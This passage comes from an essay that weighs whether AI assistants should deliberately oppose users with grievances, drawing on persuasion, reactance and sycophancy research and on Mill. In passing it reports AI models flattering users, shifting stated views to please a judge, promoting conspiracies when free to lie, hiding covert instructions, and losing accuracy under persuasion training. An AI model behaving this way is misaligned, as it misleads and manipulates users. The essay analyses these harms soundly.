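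The original complaint might also be fair, and then the danger would be that the assistant talks the user out of it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models argue either for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. Models that were free to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies.

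That safeguard works only if the model can identify what is accurate. Nobody has published the truth about the worker's dismissal, so an assistant told to oppose his account could use plausible and individually accurate points to talk him out of believing something that really happened. The evidence against backfire makes this more concerning, because an assistant that can reduce false beliefs can probably reduce true ones too.

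### Changed opinions without goodwill

Even if the assistant persuades the worker that the supervisor made an honest mistake, the worker may still despise the supervisor. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) examined this gap between opinion and hostility in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their own social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which asks questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing.

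Most of these approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the other side. Tailoring the message or holding a conversation had no detectable benefit over a single general message. The motivational interview tended to be the weakest approach and had no clear effect on views about immigration. This is weak evidence against relying on open questions to change someone's mind, though questions may still help an assistant find out what is wrong.

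Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants saw people who disagreed with them as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, respect did not increase, although participants' opinions had moved closer to their opponents'. Respect rose only in the two kinds of conversation about schools. The researchers suggest that this was because the AI often argued for tolerating different views in those conversations, so it was partly trying to persuade people to respect their opponents.

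Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found a similar separation between opinions and feelings towards opponents, with a larger change in opinion. A chatbot that steered people towards a middle position on American support for Ukraine reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and an effect remained a month later. The control chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident, which may have contributed to the difference. People who talked to the persuasive chatbot said they understood the other side better, but most measures of their feelings towards opponents did not improve. In a second experiment, on immigration, talking to the persuasive chatbot had no significant effect on how much of a dollar participants gave to someone who had started on the opposite side.

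None of these participants had been personally harmed by an opponent, and hatred of a particular supervisor may be harder to change than coolness towards a political party. If the result on schools applies here, an assistant that wants the worker to treat his supervisor decently would do better to argue for that directly, which it could do without settling who moved the stock.

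## Reactance, and users who leave

An argument that could change the dismissed worker's mind is useless if he is too angry to consider it or has already switched to a chatbot that takes his side. Contradicting people rarely strengthens their beliefs, but it could still anger them or drive them to another chatbot. Some annoyed users will stay, and others who aren't annoyed will leave because a rival is more pleasant to talk to.

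### How a threatened freedom produces resistance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm published his theory of reactance in 1966. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) sets out its four steps in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. First, people believe they are free to do, feel or think certain things. The worker may feel free to be angry with his supervisor, to believe that the supervisor framed him, and to go to the supervisor's house. Second, something threatens one of these freedoms by making it harder to exercise, as any attempt at persuasion does to some extent. Third, the threat produces reactance, a motivation to regain the freedom, which is stronger the more the freedom matters. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom.

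The worker can restore his freedom directly, by doing what he has been told not to do, which researchers call a boomerang effect. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American students under 21 who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. He can also restore his freedom indirectly, for instance by disparaging whoever threatened it or by exercising a related freedom. Both indirect routes are easy with an assistant, because he can dismiss it as biased and open another one.

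Reactance theory holds that people can't feel the loss of a freedom they never thought they had. If the worker has never considered hurting anyone, telling him he must not should provoke little reactance, though he may find it insulting. It may provoke a good deal if he has been thinking about it for weeks. A flat prohibition may therefore meet the most resistance from the few users who most need to hear it.

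For decades, researchers could not measure reactance. They inferred it when a message failed or had the opposite effect, so reactance could explain almost any failure after the fact. Reynolds-Tylus describes how Dillard and Shen changed this in 2005 with two experiments, on flossing and student drinking. They compared four accounts of reactance: counterargument alone, anger alone, both as separate reactions, and a single reaction in which anger and negative thoughts cannot be disentangled. The single-reaction account fitted the data best, with the two parts contributing about equally.

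In their method, people rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down what they were thinking as they read it. Coders then discard emotions and irrelevant remarks and count the negative thoughts that remain. Researchers usually ask separately whether people felt their freedom was threatened, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", because a badly written message can annoy readers without threatening their freedom.

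In 2013, Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants, and the combined account again fitted best. *Pushing Reactance Theory* reports an online experiment with 955 people, which found support for the sequence from threat to reactance when people receive personal advice. Giving personal advice is closer to what assistants do.

### How much reactance matters

The theory fits the data, but the correlations are fairly small. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies, in which forceful wording correlated with reactance at 0.20. If half the people in a sample read a forceful message and half reacted strongly, a correlation of that size would mean that 60% of those who read the forceful message reacted strongly, against 40% of the others. Anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23, and negative thoughts correlated with it at −0.18.

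These figures allow a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion. Its correlation with anger was 0.21. If it reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its correlation with persuasion would be about 0.21 × −0.23, or −0.05, which is very small. Even that may overstate the effect, since people who disagreed with a message from the start would be both angrier and harder to persuade. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the analysis, describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but weak, with results that varied widely between experiments.

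The forceful messages in such studies use words like "must" and "have to", while the mild ones use "could" and "consider". Both versions usually recommend the same thing. The studies therefore show that people dislike being ordered about, but are much weaker evidence of how people react to disagreement. An assistant could disagree without giving orders, for example by telling the worker "I'm not convinced he framed you".

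The results may also understate the problem for an aggrieved user. Most people care little about being free to skip flossing, but the worker may feel that his anger is all he has left. Brehm's theory predicts stronger reactance in his case, but we can't tell from the health experiments how much stronger.

### Three ways for a chatbot to object

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how people react when a chatbot objects to their plans. The study asked 158 Americans to imagine that they had resolved to do something sensible, such as eat better, save money or vote, but now intended to do the opposite. Each told a chatbot about the plan and got a reply of one or two sentences.

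All three versions of the chatbot opposed the plan. The direct one told the person what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative, sometimes after saying that it respected their choice. The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage. It began to say something disapproving, as if by accident, then stumbled and corrected itself.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
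|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers in which people said they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot caused the least anger and was the most persuasive, although it disagreed with people as much as the others did. Some people who got direct replies described a boomerang effect, including one who wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct".

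Several participants, however, called the polite chatbot bland, generic or monotonous, and one expected to forget its reply. Some people found the stumbling chatbot funny or compared it to a sarcastic friend, but it made people about as angry as the direct one did. One participant felt so ashamed after its remark about food that they would probably not have eaten at all. Shaming a user who already feels humiliated is a serious risk to take for a livelier conversation.

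The evidence that politeness reduces engagement is also weak. Cox and colleagues relied on ratings of surprise and on written comments, and did not observe whether anyone came back. The three chatbots scored about the same for grabbing people's attention and making them stop and think. The direct chatbot gave orders without reasons, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a frank reply that gave reasons. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats that change their own settings, suggests that reasons help, since people were less angry when the justification for a change was transparent.

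Participants in the chatbot experiment were also role-playing. Their average anger was low even towards the direct chatbot, perhaps because participants didn't much mind a machine criticising a burger they had only imagined.

### Making the conversation harder

Developers can also resist users by making the assistant harder to use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six such obstacles into a chatbot and had 24 people write short paragraphs with each. One version refused prompts of fewer than 20 words, and another made people draft their own answer first. A third hid the chatbot's reply until the user held down four keys at once, and a fourth showed it for only 15 seconds at a time. The fifth gave only one sentence per turn, and the sixth replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises.

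Every obstacle increased workload and frustration compared with an ordinary chatbot, and people took longer on average than when they wrote with no AI at all. They also felt more strongly that the writing was their own. Of the six obstacles, the questioning chatbot increased this sense of ownership the most, and people who used it later remembered about 78% of what they had written, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot. People may retain a conclusion better if they have worked it out themselves, which is a point in favour of open questions.

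Not every participant wanted the questions. One had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so further questions only got in the way. The worker may well be in the same position when he opens the app. Others worked around the obstacles. One padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and another pasted in the chatbot's own earlier text.

Chen and Gero did not measure reactance, and their participants could not switch to another product. Participants were earning a gift card for a task that took a few minutes, yet some still typed rows of meaningless letters to avoid writing a longer prompt, so someone with a grievance and other apps to choose from will probably tolerate little friction. Chen and Gero also tried long waits before a reply appeared, but dropped the idea partly because it risked feeling like a punishment.

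### Confrontation in counselling

Counsellors face the same problem with people who drink too much. In *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with an empathetic one, or a waiting list. Clients resisted the confrontational style more. The two styles did not differ in overall effect on drinking, but the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65).

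That correlation is weaker evidence against confrontation than it seems. The researchers randomly assigned clients to a style, but not to an amount of confrontation. Counsellors may have confronted the clients who were least willing to change, and those clients might have kept drinking whatever anyone said.

By then Miller had developed motivational interviewing, the method that Argyle and colleagues later gave to a chatbot. The counsellor avoids arguing and reflects back what the client says. Lundahl and colleagues reviewed 119 studies of the method in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (2010). They found a small benefit compared with weak alternatives such as a waiting list (0.28 standard deviations), and no significant advantage over other specific treatments (0.09). Counsellors can evidently avoid confrontation and still get about the same results as with other treatments,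 but the gentle approach has not proved especially effective.

It may matter more for people who are quick to resist. Beutler, Edwards and Someah (2018), in *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, combined 13 controlled studies of 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did considerably better when therapists were less directive (d = 0.79). Rosenberg and colleagues add that patients low in reactance do better with a clear framework, so a single style will not suit everyone. They also note that some researchers doubt whether proneness to reactance is a stable trait. Directive therapists set the agenda and give instructions, which is different from disagreeing with patients.

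Motivational interviewing was designed for people with mixed feelings about their own behaviour, such as drinkers who half want to stop. Few people half want to change their minds about immigration, which may explain why the chatbot's motivational interviews on political opinions had poor results despite this record. The worker's belief that his supervisor framed him is more like a political opinion, and evidence is probably the best way to change it. His thoughts of revenge may be more like the drinking. If he has the doubts that the Mother Jones threat assessor described in young attackers, questions could help him put them into words.

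### Acknowledge, question, refuse

An assistant could do something similar without any training to disagree. It would acknowledge what the user feels, question the conclusion he draws from it, and refuse to help him do harm. It might tell the worker:

"After nine years, that sounds humiliating. I can't tell from here who moved the stock. If he did lose everything, what would be better for you afterwards? I won't help you find out where he lives, but I can help you write an appeal tonight."

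The first sentence accepts that he is hurt without accepting his account of the theft. Research on listening suggests that this kind of attention can soften a person's views. In four laboratory experiments, Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017) found that talking to an attentive, non-judgemental listener made people more aware of the contradictions in their own attitudes and less extreme in them, without the listener having to argue or agree.

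The way an assistant words its doubts matters too. *Conversational Receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) identified wording that shows a willingness to engage with the other side, such as acknowledging the other person's point and hedging one's own claims. Writers who followed a recipe based on these features came across as more persuasive and better to work with in future. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively attracted fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Isley and colleagues found with Reddit quarrels that a model can reword a reply this way and nearly always keep its verdict.

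The refusal is the part most likely to provoke reactance, because it makes it harder for the worker to do something he may feel entitled to do. Saying "I won't help with that" rather than "You must not do that" can help a little, because it describes what the assistant will do instead of telling the worker what he may do. Cox and colleagues mention an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening when the speaker added that they were free to decline. The assistant can honestly add this when it suggests an appeal or a call to a friend, but not when it asks the worker not to carry out an attack.

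The refusal may be worthwhile even if it still makes him angry, because unlike an argument, which achieves nothing if he rejects it, a refusal withholds help whether or not he accepts the reasons.

In Moore and colleagues' chat logs, the chatbots usually gave the acknowledgement but often left out the refusal. A disagreeable assistant could easily give the refusal without the acknowledgement. None of the studies described here tested the full combination on people with a serious grievance, so the case for it rests on evidence about its separate parts.

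### Counting the users who leave

A study that measures only the users who stay can make a challenging assistant look better than it is. Suppose researchers give each user a risk score, and challenge lowers it by 0.2 points among those who stay. Those who leave switch to an agreeable rival, and their scores rise by 0.3. If p is the share who leave:

average change = (1 − p) × (−0.2) + p × 0.3 = 0.5p − 0.2

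If 10% of users leave, the average score falls by 0.15. If 40% leave, the benefit disappears, and if 60% leave, the average rises by 0.1. A company that looked only at its remaining users would see an improvement of 0.2 in all three cases.

The average can also hide who leaves. People who use an assistant mainly to hear that they are right have the strongest reason to leave when it stops agreeing with them. Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant, 50 of them have a dangerous grievance, and 100 people leave. If 30 of those who leave are from the dangerous group, that group has lost 60% of its members. The average score across all 1,000 users still falls by 0.15, even though it rises by 0.1 in the dangerous group.

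The rise of 0.3 needs justifying, however. It should be measured against what would have happened if the developer had changed nothing. If the old assistant was already as flattering as the rival, people who leave get the same flattery from another company and are no worse off. Departures would then reduce the benefit of the change but not make it harmful.

Leaving does harm only if the new assistant is worse than the old one. Assistants differ in more than how much they agree with users. In the CCDH tests, Claude usually refused to help, while Perplexity never refused. A user who moves from a cautious product to a careless one may lose both those refusals and any chance that staff will notice a threat. Leaving may help a user who gives up on chatbots and talks to his sister instead.

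Nobody seems to have measured how many aggrieved users would leave. The 54.6% of people who preferred a sycophantic assistant would not necessarily stop using one that disagreed with them. The three-week trial paid people to stay, so it doesn't show how many would otherwise have left.

Other people leave because the assistant agrees with them too much. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users had moved to rivals for this reason. One preferred Grok, xAI's chatbot, after it called his offensive joke rude. Others stayed but wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them. Such instructions came up in roughly 8% of the discussions, by the researchers' keyword count.

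These users show some demand for a franker assistant. But people who complain about flattery on a technology forum have already noticed it and want something else, so they are probably the users who least need a developer to impose disagreement on them.

### Users with nobody else

Some users value affirmation because they cannot get it anywhere else. Noshin and colleagues found that people who were isolated, or dealing with trauma or mental illness, often sought out ChatGPT's approval. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Other users on the forum worried that these groups were the most likely to become dependent on it, and both views may be right.

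In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Those with supportive friends and relatives often preferred to ask them, but others didn't have that choice. One participant was still hiding their sexuality, and another lived in a religious rural area and expected prejudice from anyone nearby. A third participant had been suicidal and said that a chatbot had suggested many ways to find help. Several could not afford a therapist.

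For such users, an assistant that disagrees by default could repeat what they already hear at home. Someone who says their family wronged them by rejecting them has a grievance, and it may be entirely justified. The effect of exclusion in the Barcelona ball game is another reason for caution, though Hobbs and colleagues' survey did not cover violence.

But the participants did not all want agreement. Many said they used chatbots because they thought them neutral or objective, and they valued advice from something that would not judge them for being gay or transgender. Others disliked flattery and called chatbots "pandering" or a "yes man". On average, the LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, although the comparison group had only 13 people. The survey is too small to show how common any of these views are,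 but it suggests that an assistant could accept who a user is and still question what they plan to do.

These users may also lose more by leaving. If the worker closes the app in a temper, he still has a sister, a neighbour and a football team. Someone with nobody else may go to a more flattering chatbot or stop confiding in anyone. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers use chatbots to build human contact instead of replacing it. For the participant in the religious rural area, that would probably mean helping them find an accepting group elsewhere, since advice to talk to the neighbours could expose them to the people they fear.

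## Autonomy, honesty and the right to be aggrieved

Deliberate disagreement could wrong users even if it changed minds, angered nobody and drove nobody away. A company may have no right to steer its users' quarrels, and its assistant may mislead users about what the assistant has concluded. Some users are also right about how others have treated them.

The case for the proposal has two premises and a conclusion:

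1. People reason better when someone opposes them.
2. AI assistants are displacing the people who would have opposed them.
3. Therefore, assistants should supply the opposition.

### Does opposition improve reasoning?

*Why do humans reason?*, by the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, supports the claim about reasoning. It proposes that people reason mainly to argue, by devising arguments and evaluating those of others. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory*, describes people as "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments but more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. When the dismissed warehouse worker broods alone, he only produces arguments, so he can collect reasons to think his supervisor framed him and accept every one. If his sister argues back, they have to defend their arguments against each other's scrutiny.

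Most people underestimate how much arguing a problem through with others helps. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked European managers, psychologists of reasoning and people in three countries to estimate how much better groups would do than individuals on a standard logic problem. Every sample underestimated the improvement.

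When a group works on a logic problem, everyone wants to find the right answer, and a member who has it can demonstrate it to the rest. In *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong* (2017), an interview with The Monkey Cage, Mercier said reasoning should work best among a few people who disagree on a point but "share some overarching goal". A man who wants revenge and an assistant trained to oppose him may have no goal in common.

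A supporter could answer that even if the user and the assistant both want to clear the user's name, the user will still judge the assistant's arguments more carefully than his own. That seems right, but he will also reject bad arguments, and an assistant that objects regardless of the case will make many of them.

### Are assistants displacing the people who object?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports the three-week trial of personal advice, cites figures that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. In the trial, people were generally still more inclined to take a problem to friends and family than to the assistant, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for those with the sycophantic assistant than for those with the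 neutral one. In *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?*, Rozado (2025) worries that people who get used to constant validation will come to prefer AI to human conversation and lose their tolerance for disagreement.

None of this shows that users are losing contact with people who disagree with them. Participants in the trial spent as much time with others as before. Friends also flatter, so some of the conversations that assistants replace would have involved no disagreement anyway. Some users had nobody to talk to before they used an assistant.

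However, time spent with friends is a poor measure of what people discuss with them. The worker could eat with his neighbour every Sunday and never mention the problem with his supervisor because he had already talked it through with an assistant. It is plausible that assistants displace particular conversations, but unproven that they displace relationships.

### Does displacement create a duty to object?

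Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that whoever displaces a benefit ought to supply a replacement of the same kind. A company whose assistant keeps people from talking to their friends could instead train it to encourage those conversations. An assistant that took over the friend's role as critic might even make the friend seem less necessary.

The best reply is that a company whose assistant flatters people has already contributed to the loss. Competition will not correct the problem, because broader social goals "do not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics", as Perry wrote in a passage that Neuroscience News quotes. The company therefore has a strong reason to stop the flattery and let the assistant object when it has grounds to, but much less reason to add objections that the assistant has no grounds for.

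### What Mill wanted from opponents

A supporter of deliberate disagreement might appeal to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In its second chapter, Mill argues that even a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma" if nobody contests it, and he writes that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but includes morals, politics, social relations and "the business of life", which would cover a quarrel at work.

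Mill then asks for two things that are hard to combine. People must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and defend them in earnest, not just from a teacher summarizing what opponents think. Yet if an important truth has no opponents, Mill says it is "indispensable to imagine them" and to give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. An assistant trained to disagree looks a lot like the "contrivance" he later wishes teachers had, which would make the difficulties of a question as vivid as if an opponent were trying to convert the learner.

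The two demands are consistent if Mill is ranking sources of opposition. On that reading, it is best to hear an opposing view from someone who believes it, and people should invent an opponent only when no such person exists. The worker's sister thinks the stock records point to him, and the supervisor presumably does too. By Mill's ranking, an assistant should encourage him to hear them out, perhaps through an appeal, before it argues their side itself.

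Mill's own example of a good contrivance, the dialogues of Plato, also relies more on questioning than on contradiction. Mill praises the way Socrates questions people until they realise that they do not understand what they profess to believe. An assistant could follow that example by asking the worker how he knew who had moved the stock, without having to claim that the supervisor was innocent.

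Mill wanted people to understand the grounds of their opinions, which is also a different aim from preventing violence. If the supervisor did frame the worker, a worker who answers every objection will end up with a stronger and better-founded grievance. Mill would approve of that result, but a developer who measured success by a drop in users' certainty would count it as a failure.

Mill did not expect opposition to help everybody either. He conceded that free discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, because people reject a truth more violently when it comes from someone they see as an opponent. He thought the benefit went to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", not "the impassioned partisan". A private chat has no bystanders, and an aggrieved user is a partisan. The experiments on backfire give more reason for hope, since contradiction seldom hardened beliefs. Mill still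 thought it worse for people to hear only one side, which is what happens to someone who takes every complaint to a flatterer.

### Can an assistant believe what it argues?

Researchers can test which positions a language model takes consistently, though philosophers disagree about whether it believes anything. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, asking each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 on which every model's position stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated these questions with another model as judge, sometimes defending their usual position and sometimes opposing it.

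All four were more persuasive when they defended their usual position, which suggests Mill's requirement may have some counterpart in machines. But when a different model compared individual arguments and was not told the debaters' usual positions, it rated the arguments against those positions as clearer and more relevant. No human judged any of the debates, so people might respond differently.

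When the models could choose a side, they also often gave up their usual position for one that suited the judge Carro and colleagues had described to them, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. An assistant's stated opinion may therefore be partly a response to its audience. Warranted disagreement comes closer to what Mill asked for than an assigned objection does, but only if the assistant forms its assessment independently of what the user wants.

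### Opposition that users request, know about or never notice

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent, so it is not paternalistic for an assistant to disagree with a user who asks it to. The worker, for example, might ask an assistant to argue the supervisor's side to help him prepare for an appeal hearing. Noshin and colleagues recommend that platforms explain sycophancy to users and tell them how to ask for a different style, which would make such requests more common.

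A request to be challenged can also cause trouble when the user's mood changes. Suppose the worker, on a calm morning, tells the assistant to challenge him whenever he talks about revenge, and at midnight he orders it to stop. The morning's request is real consent, but he should be able to withdraw it. A reasonable assistant might remind him once of what he had asked for and why, and then stop arguing. It would still refuse to help him hurt anyone, since that refusal never depended on his consent.

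If a company makes its assistant disagree by default and says so, the user has not asked for the disagreement but can discount it, turn it off or leave. This is weaker consent than a request, because many people never read such notices, and it is weaker still if every assistant on the market works the same way.

Covert opposition removes even that choice. In the live conversations for the *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving assistant to stay polite and empathic and not to disclose its instructions. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but if a company released the same assistant to the public, its users would have made no such agreement. The benefit would also be small, judging by the tiny effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

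The harm principle in Mill's first chapter helps to explain what is wrong with this. It holds that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good is a reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him", but not for compelling him. Mill would therefore not object to uninvited argument as such. The worker's sister does not need his permission to tell him he is mistaken, and neither does an assistant that openly gives its honest view. The charge of paternalism is much stronger against covert opposition, because the assistant hides something the user needs to know to weigh its arguments.

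### Does a threat to others change the answer?

The harm principle permits much more, including compulsion, once someone else is in danger. Mill applies it to conduct that is "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" means likely. Setting off for a supervisor's house with a gun is conduct of that kind, but believing that the supervisor planted some stock is not. The principle therefore doesn't justify covertly opposing a user just because they could turn violent.

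In that case, the principle would support refusing to help and perhaps alerting the police, although such reports can be mistaken. It gives less support to arguing covertly, because a measure can be justified as preventing harm only if it does prevent harm, and nobody has shown that disagreement stops attacks.

Another problem with opposing every aggrieved user is that most of them are harmless. In the earlier example of 10,000 users with bitter grievances, two of whom would attack someone, the assistant would oppose 9,998 people who would attack nobody. The policy differs from airport searches, which a supporter could cite because they also cover everyone for the sake of very few attackers. Passengers know about the search, and the staff do not have to tell them anything false. An assistant could meet the same standard by openly asking everyone who mentioned revenge what they meant, but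 not by telling them all that they were probably mistaken about their grievances.

### Arguing a view one does not hold

When the worker asks whether he is right about the supervisor, he expects to hear the assistant's assessment. If the assistant concludes that he is right but objects because it was trained to, it misleads him about that assessment. This is so even if the objection happens to be correct, because he will wrongly think the assistant found a fault in his case. A barrister who argues for a client does not deceive the court, since everyone there knows that barristers speak for whoever hires them. Conversations with an assistant have no such convention unless somebody establishes one.

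A label on an objection can show that it was assigned, but a general notice in the settings would not be enough. The invented assistant whose developer added disagreement made 69 objections and had no grounds for 31 of them. A user who had read the notice would know that some objections were assigned, but not which ones.

Labelling each assigned objection solves that problem. The 38 unlabelled objections are again right 84% of the time. But only four of the 31 assigned objections, or 13%, go to users who are wrong, because the assistant adds them only where it had judged the user to be right. Labelling them honestly would therefore amount to telling users that the objection is probably mistaken. Such objections might still be a useful exercise for users who asked for them, but it would be strange to impose them on anyone else.

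Labelling the disagreement may also remove much of its benefit, since sincere dissenters outdid devil's advocates in the experiments. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth compared a sincere challenge to "a smack on the head" that makes the hearer rethink.

Assigned opposition may still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and one of two structured methods for introducing dissent. Groups that used a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people usually debate a plan against a counter-plan. Both methods assign the opposition, so the result does not conflict with Nemeth's.

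In the same interview, Nemeth described an honest alternative used by an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm requires a memo arguing that the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write and has to stand up to questioning. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a group can get to having a real dissenter. An assistant could offer something similar by helping the worker write the supervisor's account of what happened. Nobody would have to pretend to hold a view, and the worker would do the thinking himself, though he would have to be willing.

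### Three users with the same first message

Suppose three people each write to an assistant: "She has lied about me for a year and everyone believes her. I need proof, and I want her to pay for what she did."

| Who wrote it | What happened | What an assistant that disagrees by default might do | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abused partner | Their girlfriend hits them and tells friends that they are unstable | Suggest that they have misread her, as she does herself | Taking the account seriously, a safe way to keep records, a specialist service |
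| A whistleblower | Their manager falsified safety records and blamed them | Defend the manager without having seen the records | Hard questions about the evidence, and advice on legal protection and where to report |
| A jealous ex-partner | She left him and told their friends why | Dispute whether she lied, but not his belief that he may punish her | Refusing to help him watch or find her, and telling him that she owes him nothing |

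Default disagreement harms the first person, obstructs the second and may miss what matters about the third. Default agreement is no better. Naveed and Fain found that the more sycophantic of their two flattering assistants was more likely to endorse both sides of a moral conflict. Such an assistant might well support both the jealous man and the woman he is pursuing if each consulted it separately.

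The assistant could ask what the proof is for. The whistleblower might mention a regulator and the abused partner might mention a court order, while the ex-partner might want to read her messages. Asking can help the assistant distinguish between users whom a rule about agreeing or disagreeing would treat the same.

But the ex-partner may be lying, or he may sincerely see himself as the victim. The assistant should therefore consider what its help would do if the story were false. Explaining how to keep a diary of incidents, or how courts grant protective orders, helps someone in danger a great deal and gives a stalker relatively little. Explaining how to track a phone could get someone killed. This caution has a drawback, because an abused partner may have good reason to want to know where the abuser is. A specialist who can talk to the person and check some of the facts is better placed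 to help with that.

Asking a question is a better first response to such messages than opposing every user, even without estimates of the benefits and harms, because it does very little harm to any of them. A supporter of default opposition might reply that preventing one killing is worth offending many honest people. If five of every 100 such messages come from dangerous users, opposing everyone is worthwhile only if the average benefit in each dangerous case is at least 19 times the average harm in each of the other 95. A life is worth far more than 19 insults, but the value of that life must be multiplied by the chance that an objection prevents the attack, which is unknown and may be tiny. The harm can also include a death, if doubt persuades an abused partner to stay.

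In many quarrels, each side is partly right. Mill thought it more common for conflicting opinions to "share the truth between them" than for one to be true and the other false. An assistant should be able to say both that the supervisor may have made an honest mistake about the stock and that the company may still have treated the worker shamefully after nine years' service. He is entitled to be angry about how the company treated him even if he is wrong about the supervisor, but neither entitles him to hurt anyone.

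### One company's choice, many users

If a company misjudges which grievances its assistant should oppose, it repeats the mistake with everyone who has such a grievance. A sister who misjudges her brother wrongs only him, and other people's sisters make different mistakes. If one in 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million users brought it a true complaint in a year, and a policy of opposition led it to talk one in 100 of those people out of their complaints, it would wrongly dissuade 80,000 people. Mill feared "the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling" as well as the tyranny of governments, and a handful of developers could now have considerable influence over which opinions prevail.

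They would have a powerful tool for changing people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from June 2026, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were given paid time to prepare, but the AI still changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. It also changed opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

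The AI seems to have won through the quantity of information it gave. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

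Training AI models to persuade may also make them less accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. In some conversations, they used it to score at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

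Other changes that make a model more persuasive reduce its accuracy more. An updated GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from seven months earlier, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimate that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would get 30% of its claims wrong, compared with 16% on average. A developer who rewarded an assistant whenever users became less aggrieved would also be training it to persuade, and could expect a similar loss of accuracy.

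The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive, which suggests that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Fine-tuning models on successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive. A developer could therefore penalise false claims and perhaps lose little persuasiveness, at least where fact-checkers can check the claims.

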